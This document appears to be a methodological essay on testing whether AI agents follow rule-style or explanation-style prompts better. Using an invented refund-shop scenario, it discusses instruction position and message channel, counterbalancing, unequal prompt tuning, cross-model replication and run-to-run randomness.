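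Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same estimates of sensitivity as more than 100 on one benchmark. Detecting a small difference between two kinds of prompt may take more templates. In the example with five wordings per arm, the standard error was about 4 points. With 20 wordings per arm and the same spread, it would be about 2. The experimenter could keep the total at 5,000 runs per arm by running each wording 250 times instead of 1,000.

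## The order and position of instructions

Two prompts with the same facts, length and tone can still put their instructions in different positions. Someone setting up the refund shop would probably put the explanation of supplier credit at the start, because background usually comes first, and a short list of rules at the end, next to the customer's request. A long explanation also pushes its key sentence into the middle, so the line about who pays for late deliveries might end up between a paragraph on suppliers and one on fraud. With either prompt, the order records and delivery logs the agent looks up come after the instructions, which may be thousands of tokens back by the time it decides about the refund.

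A primacy effect is an advantage for material near the beginning of the input, and a recency effect is an advantage for material near the end. But "position" can mean several things:

- Absolute position is how far the instruction is from the start of the input.
- Distance from the decision is how much text lies between the instruction and the point where the agent acts.
- The channel is the kind of message that carries the instruction. A chat model receives a system message from the developer, messages from the user, and results from tools, and its training may teach it to give them different weight.

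Moving the refund rules from the system message to just below the customer's request changes all of these at once.

The best-known position effect comes from Nelson Liu and colleagues (2024), who had models answer questions from a set of documents. Accuracy was highest when the relevant document came at the start or the end, and tended to fall when it was in the middle. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the effect to training. It finds that tasks that require recalling distant material produce primacy, tasks that mostly require recent material produce recency, and a mixture produces both. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that model architecture creates the pattern before any training, and reports that it persisted through the first 100 training steps of a model with half a billion parameters. Both papers are about how models use information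 in general, so they don't establish how much an agent's obedience depends on where its instructions are.

### Conflicting instructions in different places

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested this directly with 1,080 scenarios in which instructions conflict. In one, the model must write a response for a web service. The operator's policy requires camelCase for every field name, the user wants kebab-case, a saved memory note specifies snake_case, and so on. A reply can satisfy at most one of these instructions, and a script checks which one the model followed. Other scenarios concern which tool to call, where to write a file, the order of three steps, and whether to refuse an action.

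The researchers kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed only its delivery. To test position, they sent the user's instruction and the memory note in both orders, either inside the same message as the task or in separate messages before it. To test the channel, they sent the operator's policy in the real system message or in a user message with the same label, "Operator policy for this deployment." They ran 14 open-weight models from three families, with reasoning on and off where possible, for a total of 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies.

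The table gives the range across configurations in each family, counting only replies that followed one of the competing instructions. For gpt-oss, "system message" means the developer message, which serves the same function in that family.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the first of two instructions in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| Followed the first of two instructions in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
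| Followed a policy in the system message over a later instruction | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Effect of sending the system message last instead of first | +20 to +48 points | Not possible | +12 to +20 points |

Every model showed a primacy effect within a single message. The effect was weaker in every model when the instructions were split across messages, and in most Qwen configurations it became a recency effect. Putting the refund rules and the customer's request in one message could therefore produce the opposite order effect from sending them separately.

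The position of the task matters too. On Qwen 3, the later instruction's advantage was 17 to 29 points larger when that instruction came after the task than when both instructions came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it. If so, a list of rules placed below the customer's request would have an advantage over an explanation placed above it.

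The gpt-oss models often asked a question instead of acting, so their high figures need some qualification. If those replies count as failures to follow the policy, the share of replies that followed it falls from 63% to 35% for the smaller model and from 76% to 51% for the larger one. By this measure, the larger model still did better than the largest Qwen 3.5 model, which is of similar size and followed the policy in about 30% of replies, but the smaller one fell just below one of the other Qwen 3.5 models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which may explain the larger model's lead, but the families also differ in other ways.

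In tasks that involve calling tools or writing files, all 26 configurations followed the operator's policy less often when it came first in the real system message than when it came first as a labelled user message. The differences ranged from 6 to 49 points. Position may account for some of this, because the software that assembles the input also writes the tool descriptions into the system message. The real policy therefore sits beside those descriptions, while the labelled copy comes after them. In formatting tasks, which involve no task tools, no configuration showed a clear drop, and both gpt-oss models followed the policy more often when it was in the real developer message.

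### Bare instructions and realistic text

Most of these instructions were single lines, which look more like rules than a context prompt. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also placed each instruction as one sentence somewhere in the middle of realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, a user's request or a page of notes.

Models that had often followed the operator's bare policy followed it less often in realistic text. For the two gpt-oss models, the share of replies that followed a policy sent first fell from 76% to 46% and from 85% to 70%. For the largest Qwen 3.5 model, run without reasoning, it fell from 47% to 15%. Qwen 3 models had followed the bare policy in only 2% to 20% of replies, and five of their ten configurations followed it more often in realistic text.

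In realistic text, nearly every configuration favoured the later of two instructions from the other sources. The two gpt-oss models, which had shown little preference for either order with bare instructions, now chose the later one in 67% and 61% of replies.

One possible reason for the operator's losses is that its policy, which had stood alone at the top of the system message, was now buried in a longer prompt. Laddha and colleagues point out that the realistic versions also added length and mentioned other documents and approvals, so the policy's position alone can't explain the result. An experiment that compares a bare list of rules with a full explanation combines the same changes.

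### Configuration files with no detectable position effect

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found much less in 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A configuration file told the agent to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", which the file described as a requirement of an internal audit system. Without the file, the agent never wrote the comment.

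McMillan used a factorial design, changing each of four factors while holding the others fixed and also testing some combinations. Each condition had 50 sessions, spread evenly over five coding tasks in the main part of the study.

| Factor | Levels | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
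| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in another file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these factors had a statistically significant effect. For size and contradiction, there is also positive evidence of little or no effect. McMillan's Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for size and 19 to 1 for contradiction. There is no such evidence for position. The data show no sign of a dip in the middle (p = 0.94), but they can't exclude a small one.

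McMillan's conclusion that the design rules out position effects above about 6 points seems too strong. The top of the file scored 5.9 points higher than the bottom, with a margin of error about as large, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 12 points. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the margin is close to what one would get by treating every function as independent, and functions from the same session tend to resemble one another. In McMillan's simulations, the design had a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point shift, so a much larger effect is unlikely. But an effect of 6 or 8 points would matter in the refund experiment.

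The strongest pattern appeared within sessions, where the odds of including the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that complies 70% of the time would comply about 57% of the time ten functions later. This is consistent with instructions having less effect as more work follows them, but the study didn't deliberately vary the distance from the instruction, and McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data. The decline was steep on one of the three longer tasks, milder on another and absent on average on the third.

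The kind of code also changes during a session, which could make compliance decline even if distance from the instruction had no effect. This can't fully explain the decline, because on the analytics task compliance for components alone fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth. However, half of the sessions with any omission had their first one by the fourth function, which is early for distance to have weakened the instruction's effect.

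### Why both results can be right

Laddha and colleagues wrote their options so that none was more sensible than the others. When two such instructions conflict, the model has little besides order and source to decide between them. In most of McMillan's conditions, by contrast, nothing conflicted with the target instruction. Even the contradicting file contained only a general rule against comments inside functions, while the target was a specific requirement with a stated purpose, so the agent could reasonably treat the target as an exception to the rule.

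The two studies also moved instructions in different ways. McMillan varied position only within one file, which the agent received before starting work. The other study's closest comparison placed two instructions in the same message, and the first had the advantage. McMillan also found the highest compliance at the top of the file, although that could easily be chance. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of moving instructions from before the task to after it, which McMillan didn't test.

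Differences between models could also explain some of the gap. The gpt-oss models had almost no preference for the first or last of two bare instructions in separate messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may resemble them more than it resembles Qwen. McMillan also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 with the instruction in the middle, a second file and a contradiction all at once. Compliance changed by +2.8 and −0.8 points, and neither change was significant. The effects in the first study were often 20 points or more, while McMillan's experiment could have missed an effect of several points.

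The late parcel resembles the scenarios with conflicts more than it resembles the audit comment. Under the 30-day limit the agent should refuse, but the sentence about late deliveries suggests that the shop should pay. The position of instructions could therefore matter a good deal in an experiment on unanticipated cases, even if it hardly affects whether a coding agent adds a comment.

### System message or user message

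Pei, Zhen and colleagues (*SCOPE*, 2025) compared channels in a setting closer to ordinary agent work. Their system uses records of an agent's runs to write guidelines, such as advice to try synonyms when a search fails, and adds them to the agent's prompt. They tested several placements on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that require web research and other tools. A task counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded.

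| Placement of the guidelines | Tasks solved | Errors | Times the agent hit the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 32.7% | 1,714 | 255 |
| All in the system prompt | 46.1% | 1,461 | 227 |
| All in the user prompt | 41.2% | 1,000 | 130 |
| Lasting ones in the system prompt, task-specific ones in the user prompt | 35.8% | 1,204 | 141 |
| Saved ones in the system prompt, new ones in the user prompt | 43.6% | 1,109 | 139 |

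The system prompt beat the user prompt by eight tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Pei and colleagues suggest that guidelines in the user prompt made the agent too obedient, so it stopped early instead of exploring. The lower number of errors fits this explanation. Pei and colleagues attribute the poor result in the fourth row to conflicting priorities between the two prompts, but the arrangement in the last row also used both and did nearly as well as the system prompt alone.

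The comparison also changed position along with channel, because user prompts come after system prompts. Agents in different arms probably received different guidelines too, because the system learns from the agent's own runs.

Results from other studies are mixed on which channel works better. *Style Amnesia* (2025) found that most spoken-dialogue models followed speaking-style instructions less well when these were in system messages than when they were in user messages. When asked to speak sadly, GPT-4o did about 30% worse with the system message and GPT-4o mini about 50% worse. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) put the same instructions for finding entries in a library either in the data file or in the system prompt. The data file worked slightly better for a medium-sized library, and the system prompt worked better for a large one.

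If the account of over-obedience is right, the position where an instruction has the most influence isn't always the one that leads to the best judgment. Moving "No refunds after 30 days" next to the decision could help the agent refuse a refund to a customer who changed their mind on day 36, but also make it more likely to refuse one for the late parcel. The refund experiment should include both kinds of case with the rule at every position.

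### How order can reverse the winner

Suppose the refund agent's input has three blocks: the shop's instructions, the order records and the customer's request. The instructions are either rules or an explanation, and both versions include the fact that the shop pays for late deliveries. In this invented example, agents handle late parcels acceptably at the following rates:

| Order of the blocks | Rules | Explanation | Lead for the explanation |
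|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, records, request | 48% | 60% | 12 points |
| Records, request, instructions | 72% | 78% | 6 points |
| Request, instructions, records | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Average | 60% | 68% | 8 points |

The explanation does better in every order. But an experimenter who follows custom would put the explanation first and the rules last, and would compare 60% with 72%. The rules would appear to win by 12 points. Writing Y(form, position) for each rate, that comparison splits into two parts:

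Y(explanation, first) − Y(rules, last) = [Y(explanation, first) − Y(rules, first)] − [Y(rules, last) − Y(rules, first)] = 12 − 24 = −12.

The first bracket is the effect of form when the instructions come first, and the second is the gain from moving the rules to the end.

Someone estimating the effect of switching prompts might want to keep each prompt in its usual position. But moving a block takes almost no effort, so even a shop owner who only wants the better prompt should know how much of the gap comes from position. Here, the best choice is to put the explanation last, which the usual experiment would not have tested.

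### Balancing the order

Counterbalancing means running every order or position equally often in every arm, so that position can't favour one of them. The three orders in the table form a Latin square, an arrangement in which each block appears exactly once in each place:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Instructions | Records | Request |
| Order 2 | Records | Request | Instructions |
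| Order 3 | Request | Instructions | Records |

With 300 runs per arm and three orders that each put the instructions in a different place, the experimenter would run each order 100 times in each arm, using the same cases and wordings throughout.

A Latin square balances the position of each block, but not which blocks are next to each other. In this square, the instructions come before the request in only one of the three orders, and never directly before it. That could matter, given what Laddha and colleagues found about instructions that follow the task. Adding the three reversed orders (request–records–instructions, instructions–request–records and records–instructions–request) puts the instructions before the request in half of the orders, and makes every block directly follow every other block equally often. Six orders are manageable for three blocks, but five blocks would have 120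 possible orders, so a Latin square of five orders would be more practical.

Laddha and colleagues similarly balanced their scenarios so that each competing option came from each source equally often. A model's bias toward camelCase therefore could not make the user or the operator look more influential. Likewise, the refund experiment should not always pair the easiest cases with the same instruction order.

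A model may not accept every message order. Qwen 3.5 rejects a system message that isn't first, so one cell in the earlier table has no result. To compare channels on such a model, the experimenter can keep the instructions first and send them as either a system message or a user message. To compare positions, they can send the instructions as a user message in every condition. If the channel and position changed together, the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

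### Fixed slots and repeated instructions

Counterbalancing works best when the blocks occupy fixed slots of equal length. If the explanation is 400 tokens long and the rules are 100, the text that follows starts 300 tokens later in the explanation arm, even when the order is the same. The experimenter can edit the two versions to equal length and put the decisive sentence at the same point in each. Companies that host models may add hidden text, so the sentence's absolute position in the full input may be unknown, but the hidden text should at least be the same in both arms.

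Slots can't control how much text builds up after the instructions once the agent starts looking things up. An agent that reads ten order records will be further from its instructions than one that reads two. The experimenter can remove this difference in an additional test by giving both agents the same prepared history of tool calls and results, then asking only for the final decision. Laddha and colleagues did something like this with their tool instruction, which arrived as the result of a call already in the transcript. The main experiment should still let agents work freely, because what an agent chooses to look up may be part of a prompt's effect.

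Another way to reduce the effect of distance is to repeat the whole block of instructions, unchanged, just before the agent pays or refuses. McMillan similarly recommends that coding agents be reminded of a rule using hooks, small programs that run at set moments in a session.

An experiment that repeats instructions to test the effect of distance should repeat them in full in both arms. A developer could easily repeat three short rules but omit a long explanation, or shorten the explanation until it becomes a rule. The Decision Context study changed both the form and the delivery of its directives, which is one reason its result is hard to interpret. Repetition also adds length and may signal that the instructions are especially important, so the experiment should keep arms without it. If the gap between rules and explanation disappears when both are repeated, distance probably caused much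 of it.

The experimenter should report the result for each order as well as the average. In the example, the explanation leads by 12 points with the instructions first and by 6 with them last, so an owner whose software always puts them first should expect the larger gain. In a different experiment, if the explanation led by 10 points in one order and the rules led by 10 in the other, the average difference would be zero even though the choice of prompt mattered in both orders.

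## Prompts tuned to one model, and replication on others

Hardly anyone uses the first draft of a prompt. Suppose the refund shop's experimenter expects explanations to work better than rules, writes one prompt of each kind and tries both on a single model. The context agent refuses a refund for a late parcel, so the experimenter rewrites a sentence and tries again. After twelve revisions, the context prompt works well. The rule prompt is still a first draft, because the experimenter expected it to fail and saw nothing to fix. The comparison now measures the effect of twelve revisions as well as the effect of the kind of prompt.

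Those revisions can raise the context prompt's score in three ways:

- Unequal effort: some revisions are plain improvements, such as removing an ambiguity, that would help on any model. The rule prompt would have gained from the same attention.
- Fit to the model: other revisions work around the habits of the one model in use, and may do nothing on another model or even do harm.
- Fit to the test cases: the experimenter keeps whichever draft scores best on the cases at hand. Part of that score is luck or suits only those cases, so it disappears on new ones even if the model stays the same.

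All three favour the prompt the experimenter hoped would win, which could be of either kind.

### Unequal effort

Tuning a prompt can raise scores enough to change a ranking. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave eight models the same one-sentence instruction for solving chess puzzles, then used six automatic methods to search for better prompts. With the best method, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite went from solving 26.3% of the puzzles to 33.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 31.7% with the original instruction, and none of the methods improved its average, so Flash Lite overtook it after tuning. Tuning only one of two kinds of prompt could reverse their ranking in the same way.

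The remedy is to set equal limits on tuning in advance, so that both prompts get the same number of drafts, the same number of trial runs and roughly the same number of hours. The experimenter should also decide beforehand when tuning stops. An experimenter who stops once a prompt "works" will tend to stop tuning the favoured prompt after a lucky batch of runs. A log of every draft and its score lets readers check that these limits were followed. The log should also mention any corrections made before the experiment, because rules that the shop has corrected after every complaint for a year start with a large advantage.

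Giving both prompts the same number of revisions may not improve them equally. If ten revisions improve the explanation far more than the rules, explanations may be easier to improve, which a shop owner would want to know. An experiment that gives one prompt more revisions than the other can't show this.

### Fit to the test cases

An author who has seen the test cases can write a decisive fact into the prompt, but choosing the best of several drafts can also fit a prompt to the cases without such a leak. Suppose an experimenter writes ten context prompts, each of which would handle late parcels acceptably 60% of the time, and tries each in 50 runs. The standard error of each score is about 7 points, so the best of the ten will typically score about 71%. If the only rule prompt is equally good and scores its true 60%, the context prompt appears to lead by 11 points. Fresh runs on the same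 parcels would remove this lead, but not any advantage a draft has because it suits those particular parcels.

*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) shows how that second kind of advantage can arise. Cortex is a tool that turns a developer's corrections of a coding agent into short notes, and keeps a note only if the agent does better with it on saved tasks. In one of four runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the tool kept two notes about handling money that applied only when the agent opened one of five named files. The notes passed because those files came up in the saved tasks. In 30 attempts at new money tasks, the notes never reached the agent, and its success rate stayed at 26.7%. The money notes in the other three runs covered a whole folder and reached the agent in at least 28 of 30 attempts. A shop could make the same mistake by tuning its rules only on parcels from one courier.

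A prompt can raise success more on old cases than on new ones for reasons other than overfitting. Across the four runs, Cortex's notes raised success by 78.8 points on the tasks used to produce them (from 6.4% to 85.2%) and by 55.0 points on new tasks (from 21.5% to 76.5%). About 15 points of the 24-point difference between these gains come from agents without notes doing worse on the old tasks. The other 9 come from agents with notes doing worse on the new tasks.

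Experimenters can control for this by keeping development cases, which the writers may use for revision, apart from test cases, which nobody runs until both prompts are frozen. A random split isn't enough for an experiment on unanticipated cases. If late parcels appear among the development cases, the writer of the rule prompt will add a rule about them, and they will no longer be unanticipated. The writers could instead practise on other surprises, such as a damaged lamp or a parcel sent to the wrong customer, with late parcels kept for the test. If anyone revises a prompt after seeing the test results, the test cases become development cases and the experimenter needs new test cases.

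Lesort and colleagues partly broke this rule. They searched for prompts on 559 training puzzles, but to study how prompts carry over to other models, they chose the prompt with the best single score on the 559 test puzzles. They then ran the chosen prompts three times each, which reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but they used the same test puzzles. The gains from tuning also didn't clearly extend beyond puzzles, since the tuned models did not play significantly better moves in short games against a chess engine.

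### Guidance moved from one model to another

The most striking evidence that prompts can be fitted to one model comes from *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026). The study began with a short guidance file for each of 12 software projects that summarized the code and gave some general advice. In each round of tuning, a model invented ten bugs, tried to fix each one in a single reply using the current guidance, judged its own attempts and proposed edits to the guidance. Tuning ran for up to five rounds, and the software applied at most five edits in each. The tuning did not use any of the test tasks.

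Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, tuned the guidance and then served as the coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Shepard and Albrecht repeated the experiment with Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, a model of similar size from Nvidia, and also tested Nemotron with the guidance tuned on Qwen. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved, averaged over four trials for Qwen and measured in one trial for Nemotron.

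| Guidance | Qwen | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 28.4% |
| Starting file | 28.3% | 24.6% |
| Tuned on Qwen | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Tuned on Nemotron | Not tested | 27.0% |

The text that worked best on Qwen cut Nemotron's success to less than half of what it achieved with no guidance. (Giampieri's summary of this experiment matches these figures.)

Judging from the logs, this seems to have happened because the guidance tuned on Qwen often kept Nemotron from finishing its patches. Nemotron often wrote about what it would do instead of doing it. It produced 2,141 turns without a command, compared with 1,252 under its own tuned guidance, and finished 174 patches in its normal way of working instead of 351. In 324 cases the software then prompted it for a patch in a single reply, and none of those patches solved the task. The patches it finished normally were correct about as often with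 either guidance, 37.9% with Qwen's and 38.5% with its own.

Shepard and Albrecht conclude that tuned guidance contains calibration to one model, not knowledge that another model could use. Their table doesn't quite support this. Nobody gave Qwen the guidance tuned on Nemotron, so Qwen might have done as well with that. Nemotron also did worse with the untuned starting file, so it may cope badly with detailed instructions from any source. The tuning process also favoured Qwen. Shepard and Albrecht had developed its prompts around the format of Qwen's replies, and it made 175 edits for Qwen but only 78 for Nemotron, so the two models didn't get equal tuning effort. Even so, the drop from 27.0% to 13.2% is much larger than the variation between trials on Qwen, which had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

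The gain on Qwen has its own confound, since tuning made the guidance 63% longer on average. Tuning also changed the kind of text in the guidance. Of the 104 lines added, 47% were procedures, such as reproducing an error before fixing it, 23% were demands about the quality of the output, and only 30% described the structure of the project. Fixing failures one at a time seems to produce commands. After a dozen such fixes, a context prompt may have become a rule prompt, so experimenters should recheck both prompts against their definitions before the test.

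Other studies found milder effects. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually still beat the starting prompts, but by less than on DeepSeek, and in a few cases they did worse. In *APO-DD* (2026), prompts tuned on Qwen3.5-9B to sort messages into conversations always helped on that model, but some scored below the starting prompt on Gemma 4 12B. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested prompts for questions about images. On Qwen3.5-4B, a prompt tuned on the same model scored 75.0%, while prompts tuned by the same method on three other models scored between 71.5% and 73.1%. Tuning on the same model apparently added 2 to 4 points, although all three prompts from other models beat one that a rival method had tuned on Qwen3.5-4B.

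Very short prompts may transfer less well to other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to the minimum that a given model needed. Most of the shortened prompts still worked on other models, and those made with gemma-2-9b-it met 96.7% of the constraints on average across five others. The one made with Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five. The paper's explanation is that a model can do without content it fills in from its own assumptions, while other models still need it. A terse rule such as "No refunds after 30 days" could depend on one model's assumptions in the same way, so tuned rule prompts may transfer less well than tuned explanations, though none of these studies tested that.

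### Tuning on every model and testing on all

A crossed design tunes both kinds of prompt on each model, with equal budgets, and then tests every prompt on every model. Here are invented rates at which refund agents handle late parcels acceptably:

| Prompt | Tested on model A | Tested on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, first draft | 58% | 55% |
| Rules tuned on A | 72% | 60% |
| Rules tuned on B | 62% | 70% |
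| Context tuned on A | 80% | 64% |
| Context tuned on B | 70% | 74% |

The experimenter from the start of this section would compare context tuned on A with the first draft of the rules, and find a 22-point lead on model A. With Y(prompt) for the rate on model A, that lead has two parts:

Y(tuned context) − Y(first-draft rules) = [Y(tuned context) − Y(tuned rules)] + [Y(tuned rules) − Y(first-draft rules)] = 8 + 14 = 22.

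Only the 8 points in the first bracket come from the kind of prompt. Suppose the experimenter repeats the comparison on model B with the same two prompts. The context prompt leads by 64% to 55%, so the finding appears to replicate with a smaller effect. But if the writers had tuned both prompts equally, the lead on B would be 4 points, whichever model they used for tuning. Testing on a second model reduced the bias from unequal effort but did not remove it.

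The table also shows that, on each model, a prompt tuned on that model scores 10 points higher than a prompt of the same style tuned on the other model. If this advantage were 15 points for explanations and 5 for rules, explanations would be the riskier choice for a team that changes models every few months, even if they scored higher on its current model.

Lesort and colleagues took the best chess prompt from each of seven models and tried it on all eight, but they did not compare two kinds of prompt. Of the 49 pairs in which the prompt came from another model, 31 did better than with the one-sentence instruction, 16 did worse and two did the same. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the seven others. A prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, which only picks from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven others by 0.2 to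 3.1 points. A large gain on one model is evidently a poor guide to how well a prompt will work on others.

With two kinds of prompt and four models, a full crossing needs eight tuned prompts and 32 combinations of prompt and model. In a smaller design, experimenters can tune both kinds on two models and test them on a third that the prompt writers have never used. This can't measure how well the prompts fit each model, but it prevents fit to the tested model from favouring either kind.

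### When the model no longer makes the mistake

A prompt can also have no visible effect on a second model because that model doesn't make the mistakes the prompt was written to correct. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged the mistakes that agents made in one personal collection of files and programs, and the fix for each. The fixes were either written rules or programs that check or block what the agent does. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi later replayed five of the mistakes on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without.

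The agent finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, it never made the old mistake, with or without the fix. In the fourth, it left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the fix and in neither of the two completed runs with it. That fix was a checking program, so the result doesn't show whether written rules work.

Only one of the finished replays removed a written rule and gave the agent a chance to make the mistake the rule was meant to prevent. Agents had once quoted a decision that a later log entry reversed, and the rule told them to read the newest entry first. Sonnet 5.5 read the newest entry first in all three runs without the rule, so the rule couldn't improve on that.

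However, an agent that made the mistake half the time would still avoid it in all three runs one time in eight. The results also don't establish that newer models have stopped making the mistake. The original incidents involved Claude Opus models and another company's agent software, so Sonnet 5.5 may never have been prone to it, and the reconstructed task may have lacked whatever triggered it.

An older model in the same study shows why the arm without the rule matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated how long its tasks would take by a factor of two or more in two of three runs with a rule about time estimates, and in two of three without it. An experimenter who looked only at the difference between arms would see zero for both rules, and would miss that this one didn't work while the other apparently wasn't needed on the model tested.

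Giampieri found a similar limit on a larger scale. One set of Cortex's notes raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 20.8% to 87.5% on tasks that depended on the project's conventions. The same notes raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 88.9% to 94.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. Sonnet 5 had only 11 points left to gain, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the notes were fitted to Haiku.

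The refund experiment should therefore include an arm with no refund instructions for every model. If a new model handles 97% of late parcels acceptably without them, both prompts will probably score close to 100%, and equal scores won't show that the prompts are equally good. The experimenter should then use development runs to choose harder cases before comparing the two kinds of prompt.

### An average effect and effects that differ by model

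Even models with plenty of room to improve can respond differently to the same sentence. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models play 80 rounds of rock–paper–scissors, choosing to face either Sam or Alex in each round. For the first 40 rounds, one opponent, say Sam, was the better choice, with a 70% chance of a win, 15% of a tie and 15% of a loss. Then the odds switched, and Alex became the better choice. Some prompts included a description of the first opponent, such as "Sam is not very good at this game." A model that received this description and kept choosing Sam long after the switch was following the description rather than its own results.

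All four models showed this insensitivity when they received the rule, but the abstract shows that they differed in degree. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast held on to the rule most, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash responded more to the change. This difference explains why the article's key findings also describe Claude Opus 4.5 as having "remained flexible", which would otherwise appear to conflict with the finding about all four models. Extended reasoning had limited effects, which also varied between models.

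The experiment doesn't show that rule prompts make agents rigid. In the psychology of behaviour, a "rule" can be any statement about what leads to what. "Sam is not very good at this game" describes the situation and leaves the choice to the model, so by the definitions used here it is closer to a context prompt. Explanations, like commands, can go out of date. If the shop's supplier extends its credit to 60 days and a tool reports this, an agent with the old explanation may still refuse a refund on day 45, and how often it does so probably depends on the model.

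Averages hide such differences. Suppose the context prompt's lead over the rule prompt is 5, 3, 4 and 4 points on four models. The average is 4 points, and a shop owner could expect about that lead on any of them. If the leads were 14, 12, −4 and −6 points, the average would also be 4, but the owner would need to know which model the shop uses. Tsuchida and colleagues' results on adding a reason to a rule follow the second pattern. The average change was about −3 points, but scores dropped sharply on one model and clearly rose on another.

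To test for such an interaction between prompt and model, the experimenter should directly estimate how much the effect of the prompt differs between models. A significant effect on one model and a non-significant effect on another don't show that the effects differ, because the two could be almost the same size.

### How much agreement between models proves

Experimenters often report that a result had the same sign on every model they tried. If the kind of prompt makes no difference, chance alone decides which prompt wins on each model. With four independent models, each prompt then has a (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, probability of winning on all four, so the models will all agree one time in eight. For n models the probability of agreement is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at six models. An experimenter who named the winner in advance could use 1 in 16 for four models, because only that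 prompt's wins would count.

This calculation does not account for effect size. Ye's comparison of a full data contract with an emptied one also covered four models, but the differences were at least 26 points, which is much stronger evidence than four leads of 2 points would be.

The calculation also assumes that the models' results are independent, which is doubtful for models of one family. A developer may reuse training data and methods from one model to the next, so two versions can respond to a wording in the same way. If an experiment used two pairs of models and the members of each pair always agreed, it would have only two independent results, and those would have the same sign half the time by chance. More generally, if the chance errors in n results have an average correlation of ρ, the average of those results is about as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent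 ones. With ρ = 0.5, the average over four models is about as precise as the average of 1.6 independent results.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely 11 models agree on yes-or-no questions about short passages. It used r², the share of the variation in one model's leaning towards yes or no that can be predicted from another's. The highest r² was 0.956, between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. But Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, reached 0.852, slightly higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. Knowing whether two models come from the same company is therefore not enough to tell how similarly they will behave.

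Chlenski and colleagues also deleted one sentence of the input at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the answers of different models. This is closer to what a prompt experiment measures, which is the effect of a piece of text. These effects were less similar across models than the answers were, with a median r² of 0.451 compared with 0.718. The two Llama models were again the most similar, at 0.826. An experimenter who wants four separate pieces of evidence should therefore choose models from four developers. If two models come from the same family, the experimenter should report results by family as well as by model.

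If models from four developers are all given the same two prompts, an advantage in one prompt's wording or content would probably recur on each new model and look like an effect of explanations. Replication on more models can show that a result isn't specific to one model, but showing that it isn't specific to those two prompts requires new prompts.

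## Results from a single run

Even if the two refund prompts match in facts, length, wording, position and tuning effort, one could still score higher by chance. An agent given the same prompt and the same late parcel twice may pay the refund once and refuse it once. If the experimenter runs each case only once per arm, chance differences like this can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

### Why the same prompt gives different results

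Most of the variation between runs comes from deliberate random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical.

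Rounding can make a model reply differently to the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A company that hosts a model processes requests from several customers in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The reply to one customer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

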